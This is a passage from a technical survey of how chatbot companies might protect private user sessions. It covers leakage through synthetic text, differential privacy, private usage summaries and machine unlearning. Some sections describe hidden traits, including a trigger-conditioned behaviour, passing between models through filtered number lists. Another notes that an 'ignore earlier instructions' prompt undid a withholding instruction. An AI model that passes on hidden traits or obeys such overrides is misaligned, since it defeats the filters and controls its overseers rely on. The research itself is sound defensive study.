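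To measure leakage, Hong and colleagues took 1,000 MultiWOZ conversations, 200 for each of five services, and listed the customers' preferences, such as price range, location and type of food. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on the original conversations and another on 200 invented ones per service. Then they hid a preference and asked each model to choose the missing value from a list. The model trained on the originals often reproduced the customers' preferences. The model trained on invented conversations did about as well as GPT-3.5, which had not been trained on either set.

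This is good evidence that the method discards values that don't belong in a flowchart, but weaker evidence about privacy in general. A multiple-choice question about restaurant prices doesn't test whether an outsider could extract training data from the model or tell whose conversations the company used. GPT-3.5 is also an imperfect baseline, because it differs from Llama 3 in more than its training on these conversations. Llama 3 before fine-tuning would have been a better one.

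The researchers did not test the flowchart for leaks. They write that it contains only high-level logic and poses no privacy concern, so they reject differential privacy as adding noise for little benefit. But they try to select the fewest conversations that cover every request, so an unusual step in the flowchart may come from a single customer. Merging doesn't remove such steps, because those that match nothing else stay as they are. Keeping only steps found in many customers' conversations would protect people better but lose the rare procedures.

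Some users want to keep the procedure itself secret. A flowchart of the session about the proof would include "add the error terms, then take absolute values", which is all a rival would need. A bank might similarly object to sharing its method for handling overdue loans with three competitors. Extracting the procedure would remove customer data but wouldn't keep the method from those competitors.

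### Traces in synthetic text

In the flowchart system, the model that writes the new conversations was not trained on the private ones. A company could instead fine-tune a model on private sessions, have it generate similar text, and train the next model on that text. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker can learn about the original data from the generated text alone.

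They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on short movie reviews or on news articles, and had it write a synthetic collection as large as the original. Half of 1,000 canaries were in the training data. The attacker sees only the synthetic text, counts which words follow which, and uses the counts to estimate how probable each canary is. The score compares this estimate with the same estimate for other synthetic collections, written by models whose training data the attacker knows:

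score = probability of the canary, judged from the tested collection / average probability, judged from the comparison collections

The attack on the synthetic text reached an AUC of up to 0.74 on movie reviews and 0.68 on news, for canaries that resembled the rest of the data and appeared 12 times each. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model's probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.99 on the same canaries. The synthetic text therefore revealed part of what the model had memorized. In another comparison, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

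Hardly any of this was copying. On average, 4.9 of the four-word sequences in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary had been in the training data, and 4.1 when it had not. For eight-word sequences, the average was about 0.1 in both cases. A company that searched the synthetic text for private sentences would find none, but the word-pair statistics had shifted enough for the attack to work.

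The risk also depends on the kind of text. The more unusual a canary was, the better the model memorized it, but very unusual canaries left almost no trace in the synthetic text, because a model asked for a movie review is unlikely to write anything like them. An API key is therefore fairly safe from this attack. On movie reviews, the most exposed canaries had an ordinary opening and a strange ending, with an AUC of 0.76. The opening makes the model likely to start writing something similar, and the ending is distinctive enough to recognize. A question about a numb hand that leads into an unusual personal history has much the same structure.

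These figures reflect a demanding audit more than a likely attack. Each canary appeared at least 12 times, and the attacker had the rest of the training data and four comparison models. A session that appears only once should be much harder to detect. Other researchers have built generators that use differential privacy to put a formal limit on such leaks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

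Text written by one model can also influence another model in ways unrelated to what the text is about. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student becomes more likely to answer with cats when asked for its favorite animal.

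Skills can also pass this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed anything that mentioned spelling or counting letters. A student trained on the rest improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In the same paper, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and a student picked up the habit from training on the teacher's lists of numbers. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

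In these cases, the text contains nothing for a filter to detect. A company would face this risk if it trained one model on private sessions, had that model write harmless exercises, and trained its next model on those exercises. The severity of the risk depends on several conditions that researchers disagree about.

The first experiments found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in either direction between two families of open models, Qwen and OLMo. Students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

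Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model. It appeared when they trained a LoRA add-on of the right size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found that none of these conditions is strictly necessary. They got transfer in a 160-million-parameter model while training all its weights. They also tried many combinations of training settings with different teacher-student pairs, and counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

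| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can cross between unrelated models, but it is usually weak. This fits the negative results reasonably well, since a search over many settings will find small effects that a single test would miss. The effect is strongest when a company builds a new model from its own earlier ones.

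Transfer also depends on the task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further kinds of training task, but summarization gave mixed results. The student picked up a preference for whales almost completely but did not pick up a preference for giraffes at all. A company that has a model summarize sessions before training therefore can't assume the summaries are either safe or unsafe.

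For private sessions, how strongly the teacher has learned something matters most. Dubiński and colleagues used 39,600 examples to teach letter counting and, in a harder test, 50,000 examples to teach a made-up numerical function. Students trained on the teacher's words learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function. Only students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens learned part of it. A debugging trick that appears in thousands of sessions might pass from model to model this way. A key or an idea that appears in one session is much less likely to, though these experiments did not test whether a single private record could be passed on. A company can largely avoid the problem by using a writer model that has never trained on private sessions, as the customer-service system did, but anything that model reads while writing can still end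 up in the text.

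## Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any one contribution can change the model, whereas filtering and rewriting change the training text without limiting what the model retains from it. Because the limit applies whatever a contribution contains, it protects details that no filter would detect, such as the idea for the proof. But it also reduces what the model learns, especially rare knowledge.

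### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of examples. This is a list with one number per weight, showing how to change the weights to lower the loss. DP-SGD limits each example's share of the gradient, then hides what is left under random noise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version with these steps:

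1. Pick a random batch in which every example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every entry in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

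As a formula, the gradient that reaches the model is

(sum of clipped gradients + noise with standard deviation σC) / batch size

where σ, the noise multiplier, sets how strong the noise is compared with the largest possible effect of one example.

Take a model with only two weights, a batch of four sessions and C = 1.

| Session | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the API key | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
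| Second | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Third | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| Fourth | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |

Without clipping, the sum would be (3.3, 4.9), with most of it coming from the session with the key. After clipping, the sum is (0.9, 1.7), and removing that session would move it a distance of only 1. With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.7, 1.1), which turns the sum into (0.2, 2.8). Anyone who sees only this result can't be confident that the session was in the batch.

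The noise has also distorted the update from (0.225, 0.425) to (0.05, 0.7). A batch of 400,000 sessions with the same mix of gradients would have the same average, but the noise in each entry would shrink to about 0.0000025. Private training therefore needs huge batches, which take a lot of computation.

Each step still reveals a little, so the company uses an accounting program to work out the total ε from σ, the number of steps and each example's chance of selection. Random selection lowers the total because an observer doesn't know which steps used a given session. The total also grows more slowly than the sum of the steps' ε values, because what an observer learns at different steps partly cancels out. For 100,000 steps with ε = 0.001 each, addition gives ε = 100, which guarantees almost nothing, but a standard theorem gives about 2.2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

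### Protecting everything from one user

Standard DP-SGD protects each training example separately, so people who contribute more examples get weaker protection. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, mention chatbot users as one group this affects. Contributions can be very uneven. In the Enron emails they used for training, the median sender had written two emails and one had written 5,049.

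For private sessions, a privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's data is better than one that covers each session separately, because a person's sessions overlap in content. If a user mentions her numb hand in 20 sessions, a model can learn about it even when no single session has much influence.

A company can provide this guarantee in two ways. With example sampling, it caps the number of sessions per user, discards the rest, and adds enough noise to hide all of a user's remaining sessions at once. With user sampling, it picks random users instead of random sessions, averages the gradients from several of each user's sessions, and clips each average so that a user with 50 sessions has the same maximum effect on the summed gradient as a user with one.

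In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2024), Charles, Ganesh and colleagues compared these methods on a 350-million-parameter model and posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They proved that example sampling needs much less noise than older calculations implied, because ε grows almost in proportion to the cap under their accounting but exponentially under the older method. The best cap was close to the median number of posts per user. On the forum posts, user sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest at small ε and with a lot of computing power.

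User sampling is harder to set up because the company has to keep user identifiers attached to the data throughout training. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), none of the well-known libraries for private training offered the method ready-made. Implementation details can also weaken a guarantee. Charles and colleagues calculated ε as if they had picked each batch independently at random, but to save time they shuffled the data and went through it in order. They warn against using this shortcut to report a guarantee for real private data.

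Chua and colleagues measured the loss of quality on the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older model. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the Enron emails with user sampling but no noise gave a perplexity of 18.6. With a guarantee for each sender, perplexity rose sharply even at ε = 8, the loosest of the three settings, where it was 28.3. It was 33.4 at ε = 1 and 35.1 at ε = 0.5. The increase was much smaller on summaries of books, from about 24 to 27, where the guarantee applied to each book.

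### A private language model and a private keyboard

Google has also released models trained with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open model trained this way from the start, on web pages, code and scientific articles. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes small models trained on what people typed on Google's phone keyboard.

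| Work | Parameters | Unit | ε | δ | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VaultGemma* | 1 billion | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11.2% on trivia questions, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B |
| Charles and colleagues | 350 million | Forum user | 1 to 64 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Better than no fine-tuning at every ε |
| Xu and colleagues, seven models that rank candidate words | About 6.4 million | Phone | 5.1 to 9.6 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Fewer corrections and faster typing than with the models they replaced |

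VaultGemma's developers trained it with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. They judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 39.1% on a test of everyday reasoning, while a GPT-2 model from 2019 scored 47.9%. VaultGemma also trails Gemma 3, but privacy doesn't explain the whole gap because Gemma 3 is a newer design. When the developers gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages, it did not reproduce the rest of any of them, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some passages.

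The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, and would be much weaker for all of one person's data. Suppose a company trained on a coding session of 100,000 tokens with the same guarantee. The session would fill 98 sequences, and adding up their ε values would give 196. Repeated documents also weaken the guarantee, because it treats each copy as separate. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times, so ε for a short document could be as high as 14, and including that document could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 1.2 million.

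The guarantee for the keyboard models covers a more useful unit, everything from one phone, though this covers a whole person only if she uses just one. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's typing, clips the resulting change and sends it to Google, which combines the changes from at least 6,500 phones and adds noise. Having more phones generally allowed a stronger guarantee, meaning a lower ε. For candidate ranking, ε was 9.6 in European Portuguese, with an estimated 830,000 phones, and 5.1 in Russian, with an estimated 6.6 million.

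Differential privacy barely changed how often people accepted the keyboard's suggestions. In live tests of next-word prediction, people accepted 0.39% fewer suggestions in US English than with the earlier model trained without differential privacy, and 0.18% more in Brazilian Portuguese. But private training should do best on tasks like predicting common phrases, and these models are at least 150 times smaller than VaultGemma.

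### Why large private models are hard to train

McKenna and colleagues trained models of 6 sizes, with up to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels, and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computing power. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. More computing power eventually brings little improvement. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point comes at 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters.

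McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would require text from a billion people, even with a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10). The largest chatbot companies may be among the few that could collect data on this scale. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) put the number of daily chatbot users in the hundreds of millions. A company would also probably fine-tune an existing model on users' sessions, which should require less data because the model has already learned the language. McKenna and colleagues leave the question of how fine-tuning scales to later research.

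Work since VaultGemma has moved in this direction. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), by Google researchers, presents tools for privately fine-tuning custom models. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a code-completion model, which is close to training on coding sessions.

### The loss of rare knowledge

The theory predicts that a private model will do worst on rare cases, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that such models also make false statements where they lack knowledge. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics whose Wikipedia articles were written after 2020, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a private model, were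 correct, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma had probably trained on those Wikipedia articles, but it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL (39.1%), which was released before any of them existed.

Private fine-tuning did less damage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 articles, with a privacy unit of 512 tokens. On AI topics that were new to the model, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning. This share rose to 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy and 33.8% at ε = 16, but was 31.6% at ε = 8, so at that setting the model had gained no measurable knowledge of these topics. Its knowledge from ordinary pretraining remained intact. Private fine-tuning on user sessions would probably preserve a model's general abilities and mainly reduce what it learns from new information in the sessions.

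The researchers then trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country, to see how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total.

The model learned much less than the guarantee permits. At ε = 13, one record can make an outcome up to 442,000 times as likely, so in principle a single appearance could have been enough. The threshold of 900 doesn't carry over to a large company, because bigger datasets and batches allow less noise at the same ε. Still, the experiment shows that private training can keep a model from learning a debugging trick that hundreds of users share, as well as the key that only one of them typed.

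### Preference and reward training

Ratings may be easier to protect than text, because a model needs to learn only people's general preferences from them. Direct preference optimization trains a chat model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a private version that performs about as well as the ordinary one across several models and tests. This version protects individual preference records, and the paper leaves protection for whole users to future work.

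*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies differential privacy only while training the reward model, then uses that model to train the chat model. The method relies on post-processing, the property that nothing computed from a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the private data again. The method did better than earlier private ones on Gemma 2B and a public set of human preferences from Anthropic.

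If the company also uses users' own messages as prompts when it trains the chat model, the private data enter a second time without protection. To prevent this, the company would have to get the prompts elsewhere or make this second stage of training private too. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt as its unit of privacy in reward training, but a user who returns to the same problem supplies many prompts.

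### Private synthetic conversations

Post-processing also lets the company produce synthetic conversations with a privacy guarantee. The company fine-tunes a generator on real sessions with DP-SGD, then uses it to write new ones. Staff can read and correct the new conversations and train any number of models on them without increasing ε. The guarantee covers the leak that *The Canary's Echo* found, in which statistics of ordinary synthetic text revealed what the generator had trained on.

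In an early test described in the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, then trained classifiers on synthetic reviews it generated. With the large version of GPT-2, adding differential privacy made almost no difference to the classifiers' accuracy. Without differential privacy, the generator reproduced canaries, which are unique strings planted in the training data to test for memorization, 80% of the time. But classifying reviews depends on common phrases, so the classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that private synthetic text would preserve an unusual diagnosis or a rare software fix.

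More recent work has tried this on chatbot conversations. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains the generator with reinforcement learning and includes samples based on WildChat at ε = 1. The hard part is keeping enough variety, because a generator that has learned only what many users share will write variations on the same common requests.

### Private summaries of how people use chatbots

Differential privacy can also protect aggregate statistics about what people ask for. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for doing this. A language model first reduces each conversation to a short summary and some keywords. The system then groups similar conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the keyword counts in each group, and keeps only the top keywords. Another model writes a description of the group from those keywords.

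Suppose 4,000 conversations in a group contain "headache" and one contains the name of the user's employer. Urania adds noise to each keyword's count, with a standard deviation of, say, 20, and keeps keywords whose noisy counts are above 100. "Headache" will always pass. The employer's name would pass only if the noise were about five standard deviations, which happens less than once in three million tries. This protection doesn't depend on a filter recognizing the name as private.

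Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) has a similar design. *SHIP* (2026), a later method for private summaries, calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, also identifies the formal guarantee as what Urania adds. Clio relies on aggregation thresholds, which leave out groups with too few conversations or users, and on a language model to remove private details. Thresholds work well against accidental disclosure but are weaker against someone who manipulates the count. Suppose a system publishes a summary of any group with at least 100 users, and an attacker opens 99 accounts and asks about the same rare illness in the same small town from each. If the summary appears, the attacker learns that at least one other person asked about it. If the system added enough noise to the count, the attacker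 could not be sure.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Google researchers later used Urania to compare how people use AI image tools. They cite earlier tests in which evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those of a non-private system, and a membership attack found little leakage. But a preference for clear summaries doesn't show how many rare topics Urania missed.

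Differential privacy protects what the system publishes but doesn't stop staff from reading the conversations during the analysis. In Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, phones encrypt the data and specify which processing steps may decrypt it. The analysis runs inside protected hardware, and only results with a per-user privacy guarantee leave it. Slides from a USENIX conference (2026) give ε = 1 per user for discovering topic labels. At that time, the system handled up to about 100,000 inputs per run with a 4-billion-parameter model.

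### Whether a large ε still protects anything

Many of these guarantees have an ε between 5 and 16, which looks weak by the formal definition. McKenna and colleagues write that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference. They add that other researchers have found even larger values effective against reconstruction attacks, in which someone tries to recover the training data.

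Both statements can be true because an attacker trying to recover a long secret starts with a very small chance of success. The table shows the highest chance that a per-user guarantee allows, ignoring δ. As before, a model trained without her data has a one in a million chance of producing her idea for the proof.

| ε | Producing her API key in one attempt | Producing her idea for the proof | Certainty that she was in the data, starting from 50% |
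|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0007% | 88% |
| 8 | 9 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | No limit | Over 99.99% |

The key is safe at every value of ε in the table, and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ adds far more risk than ε does. For the proof, the guarantee is still useful at ε = 8 but worthless at ε = 20. Neither value gives formal protection against someone trying to learn whether a particular user was in the training data.

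Defenders of large ε values also argue that the formula assumes the worst possible data and an attacker who may know every other record, while real attackers know much less. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes a related criticism, that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, although customers of a deployed chatbot see only its outputs. The experiment with invented facts also supports the defenders, since the model learned much less than ε = 13 allowed. This is good evidence of protection against known attacks on typical data, but it isn't a guarantee, and a company that relies on such evidence should report the attacks it tried along with ε.

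### Private facts that many users mention

A small ε per user does not protect someone whom many users write about. Suppose 40 employees ask a chatbot how to support a colleague who has just received a diagnosis. The colleague has never used the chatbot, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Even at ε = 2 per user, the model could learn the diagnosis from those 40 accounts without violating the guarantee. Removing duplicates won't help much, because each employee words the question differently. McKenna and colleagues warn that companies training on user data may need other protections besides differential privacy.

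### What providers have promised

Xu and colleagues announced that every neural model for next-word prediction in Gboard, Google's keyboard, had a differential privacy guarantee, and that Google would require one for all future Gboard language models of this type. That commitment doesn't extend to training chatbots on conversations. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to public text and code, and Urania's applies to summaries. The OpenAI statements about ChatGPT quoted earlier describe filters, the removal of duplicates and trained refusals. They contain no ε or unit of privacy, so a user can't work out from them how much her sessions could change the model.

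## Removing a session's influence after training

Filters, rewriting and differential privacy all work before or during training, so they may not help a user who later asks a company to delete her session. The company can delete its log of the session, but this doesn't change the weights of a model it has already trained. It can stop the model from repeating the session, but this leaves what the model learned in place. Or it can try to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the session, which researchers call unlearning. Retraining without the session achieves this but takes a lot of compute, and methods that take less often hide the content without removing it.

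### Blocking an output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the effect of training data from suppressing a model's outputs. A company can suppress outputs with a filter around the model, a hidden instruction, or further training that makes certain replies less likely.

Hidden instructions are easy to undo. In *DUET* (2026), an instruction to withhold the content of the Harry Potter books cut a model's score on 500 questions about them from 40.0 to 4.5. When the prompt also told the model to ignore earlier instructions, the score returned to 37.6. Training the same behavior into the weights made it much harder to undo.

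But changing the weights can also suppress information without removing it. *GRIP* (2026) describes how this happens in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Unlearning can train such a model to route questions away from the subnetworks that contain the answer while leaving those subnetworks intact. Someone with the weights can then force the model to use them again.

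### Exact unlearning

Training involves chance, so two honest runs on the same data produce different weights, and there is no single "model without the session" to aim for. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define exact unlearning by comparing distributions:

distribution of models after training on the session and unlearning it = distribution of models trained without it

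Differential privacy does not meet this standard, because it allows each record to have a small influence on the model. Only ε = 0 would rule out all influence, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data.

Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The company splits its data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each session affects only one model, so to remove a session the company retrains only that model.

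Suppose the company has a million sessions in 20 shards of 50,000. It also divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000 sessions. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights, then trains it on the first two slices and saves again, and so on up to all 50. With one pass per step, each model processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 sessions, counting repeats

and all 20 models together process 25.5 million. To delete a session, the company goes back to the weights it saved just before that session's slice came in, and repeats the later steps without the session.

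| Position of the deleted session | Sessions to process again | Share of the full training |
|---|---|---|
| Last slice | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Average over all slices | 858,500 | 3.4% |
| First slice | 1,275,000 | 5.0% |

The time saved shrinks quickly as more people ask to have their sessions removed. If one user's 50 sessions are spread at random, they affect 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18 of the 20 models. The company can avoid this by keeping each user's sessions in one shard, but requests from many users will still affect many shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards, or about 60 requests here.

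Sharding also reduces accuracy. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletions from a collection of purchase records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image classification task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions and lost 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

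For a large chatbot, the company would have to run 20 models for every reply. Each would be trained on a twentieth of the data, which would be less likely to include a rare case. The company would also have to set up SISA before training, because it can't be applied to an existing model. A more practical version would shard only the fine-tuning, with one base model trained on public text and a small add-on trained on each shard of sessions.

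### Approximate methods

Most unlearning methods start from the trained model and adjust its weights. They use a forget set (the data to remove) and usually a retain set (a sample of data whose effect should stay).

Gradient ascent runs training backward. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the weights, and gradient ascent adds it:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

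Gradient ascent makes a session less probable by raising the model's loss on it. Because this loss has no upper limit, the method keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the session, which damages other abilities that use the same weights. Gradient difference is intended to prevent this damage by minimizing the loss on the retain set (data the model should still handle well) minus the loss on the forget set (the session to be removed).

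Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the session as a reply the model should avoid, and uses a loss that levels off:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old and p_new are the session's probabilities before and after the change, and β sets how quickly the push to lower that probability fades. At β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.02 once the session is a hundredth as probable, so lowering the probability further can reduce the loss only slightly. A related method, preference optimization, trains the model to answer "I don't know."

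Other methods edit the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text, called its representations. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the representations of the forget set toward one random point and holds those of the retain set near their old values:

loss = (distance from the random point, forget set)² + (distance from the old values, retain set)²

This can remove too much. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU also reduced the model's accuracy on their majors from 99% to 19%, while the researchers' own method, PINT, kept it at 97%. RMU pushes all the representations to one point, whereas PINT only makes them statistically independent of the next token, so that they no longer help predict the forgotten text.

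Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities on ordinary text. For each token, the student minimizes

Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

over all possible next tokens. If the company first suppresses the unwanted content in the teacher and starts the student from random weights, the student learns only what the teacher's probabilities on that text reveal.

### What the benchmarks measure

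TOFU is a test built on 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model facts about all of them, try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare the result with a model that never learned about those authors. For each question, they calculate the probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to the right one. A statistical test checks whether these ratios follow the same distribution in both models. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) count a p-value above 0.1 as a pass, which means only that the test found no clear difference. They also measure utility, a combined score for how well the model does what it should still be able to do.

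| Method, on Llama 3 | Utility (0.62 before unlearning) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 10⁻²² |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.26 |

UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck developed, finds the part of the weights that encodes the target facts and removes it. It was the only one of seven methods to pass. Small deletions are easier. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that most methods forget acceptably when they have to remove only two authors. This may be partly because, with fewer answers, the statistical test is less likely to find a difference.

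MUSE uses real BBC articles and Harry Potter books to measure whether a model can still recite the text, whether it can still answer questions about the content, whether a membership test still detects the text, and how much other knowledge survives. *SHRED* (2026) explains that the membership score can be too low or too high. A negative score means the text still looks like training data, while a positive one means the model assigns it a lower probability than text it has never seen, which also sets it apart.

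Shkabrii and colleagues compared seven methods on MUSE and other tests, trying about 2,400 settings. With PINT, a model could recite the BBC articles no better than a retrained model while keeping 91% of its utility. But with every method, the model lost at least a third of its utility before it answered factual questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained one. Removing wording is therefore easier than removing content, and the user with the unpublished proof needs the content removed. The results are better for some broad topics. In a model with 70 billion parameters, PINT reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by 0.2 points.

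### When a good score misleads

A membership test that does no better than chance may not show that a model has forgotten a record, because the test can score far below chance on a model that was not fine-tuned on that record. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. On those 200 records, a fair test should give the second model an AUC of about 0.5. With book excerpts and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the AUC was 0.257.

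The comparison was flawed because the benchmark had chosen its "unseen" excerpts for being probably absent from the original model's pretraining data, so they differed from the deleted excerpts in ways unrelated to fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted excerpts with unused ones from the same pool, the AUC was 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. An auditor using the wrong comparison could fail a company that had honestly retrained its model, or pass one that had not.

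On a collection of scientific texts, where the test was valid, they audited three approximate methods: versions of gradient ascent and NPO that also trained on retained data, and SCRUB, which trains a student to disagree with its teacher on deleted data. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

- The AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on deleted records had to move at least half as far as retraining would move it, while the loss on retained records moved by no more than a fifth of that distance.
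- Perplexity could rise by at most 10%.

No setting they tried met all three. Some models passed the membership test only because unlearning had badly damaged them.

A company can also compare its model before and after unlearning. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures whether the model's probabilities for deleted records changed differently from its probabilities for retained ones. A difference is evidence that the company acted on a deletion request, but not that it removed all of the records' influence. Gulati and Wunder point out that someone with both versions of the model may be able to work out which records people asked to delete.

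### Bringing the material back

Researchers test for hidden content by training the unlearned model a little more and measuring how fast the content returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested an unusually favorable case for unlearning. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a second on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so matching the outputs had not removed what it had learned about Korean.

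The English-only model is needed for comparison because any model can learn Korean from Korean text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore divides the forgotten material into two parts, trains the model on one, tests it on the other, and compares its recovery with that of a model that never saw either part. Slow relearning can also mislead, because an edit that badly damages a model can make it look resistant to relearning, as *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

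The attacker's choice of training data also matters. *RepSelect* (2026) found that, for every unlearning method tested, no other attack it tried was stronger than fine-tuning on data closely related to the forgotten topic. An attacker can easily find such data for the user's proof, because textbooks cover the same area of mathematics, but her API key is random, so an attacker can learn little about it from other text.

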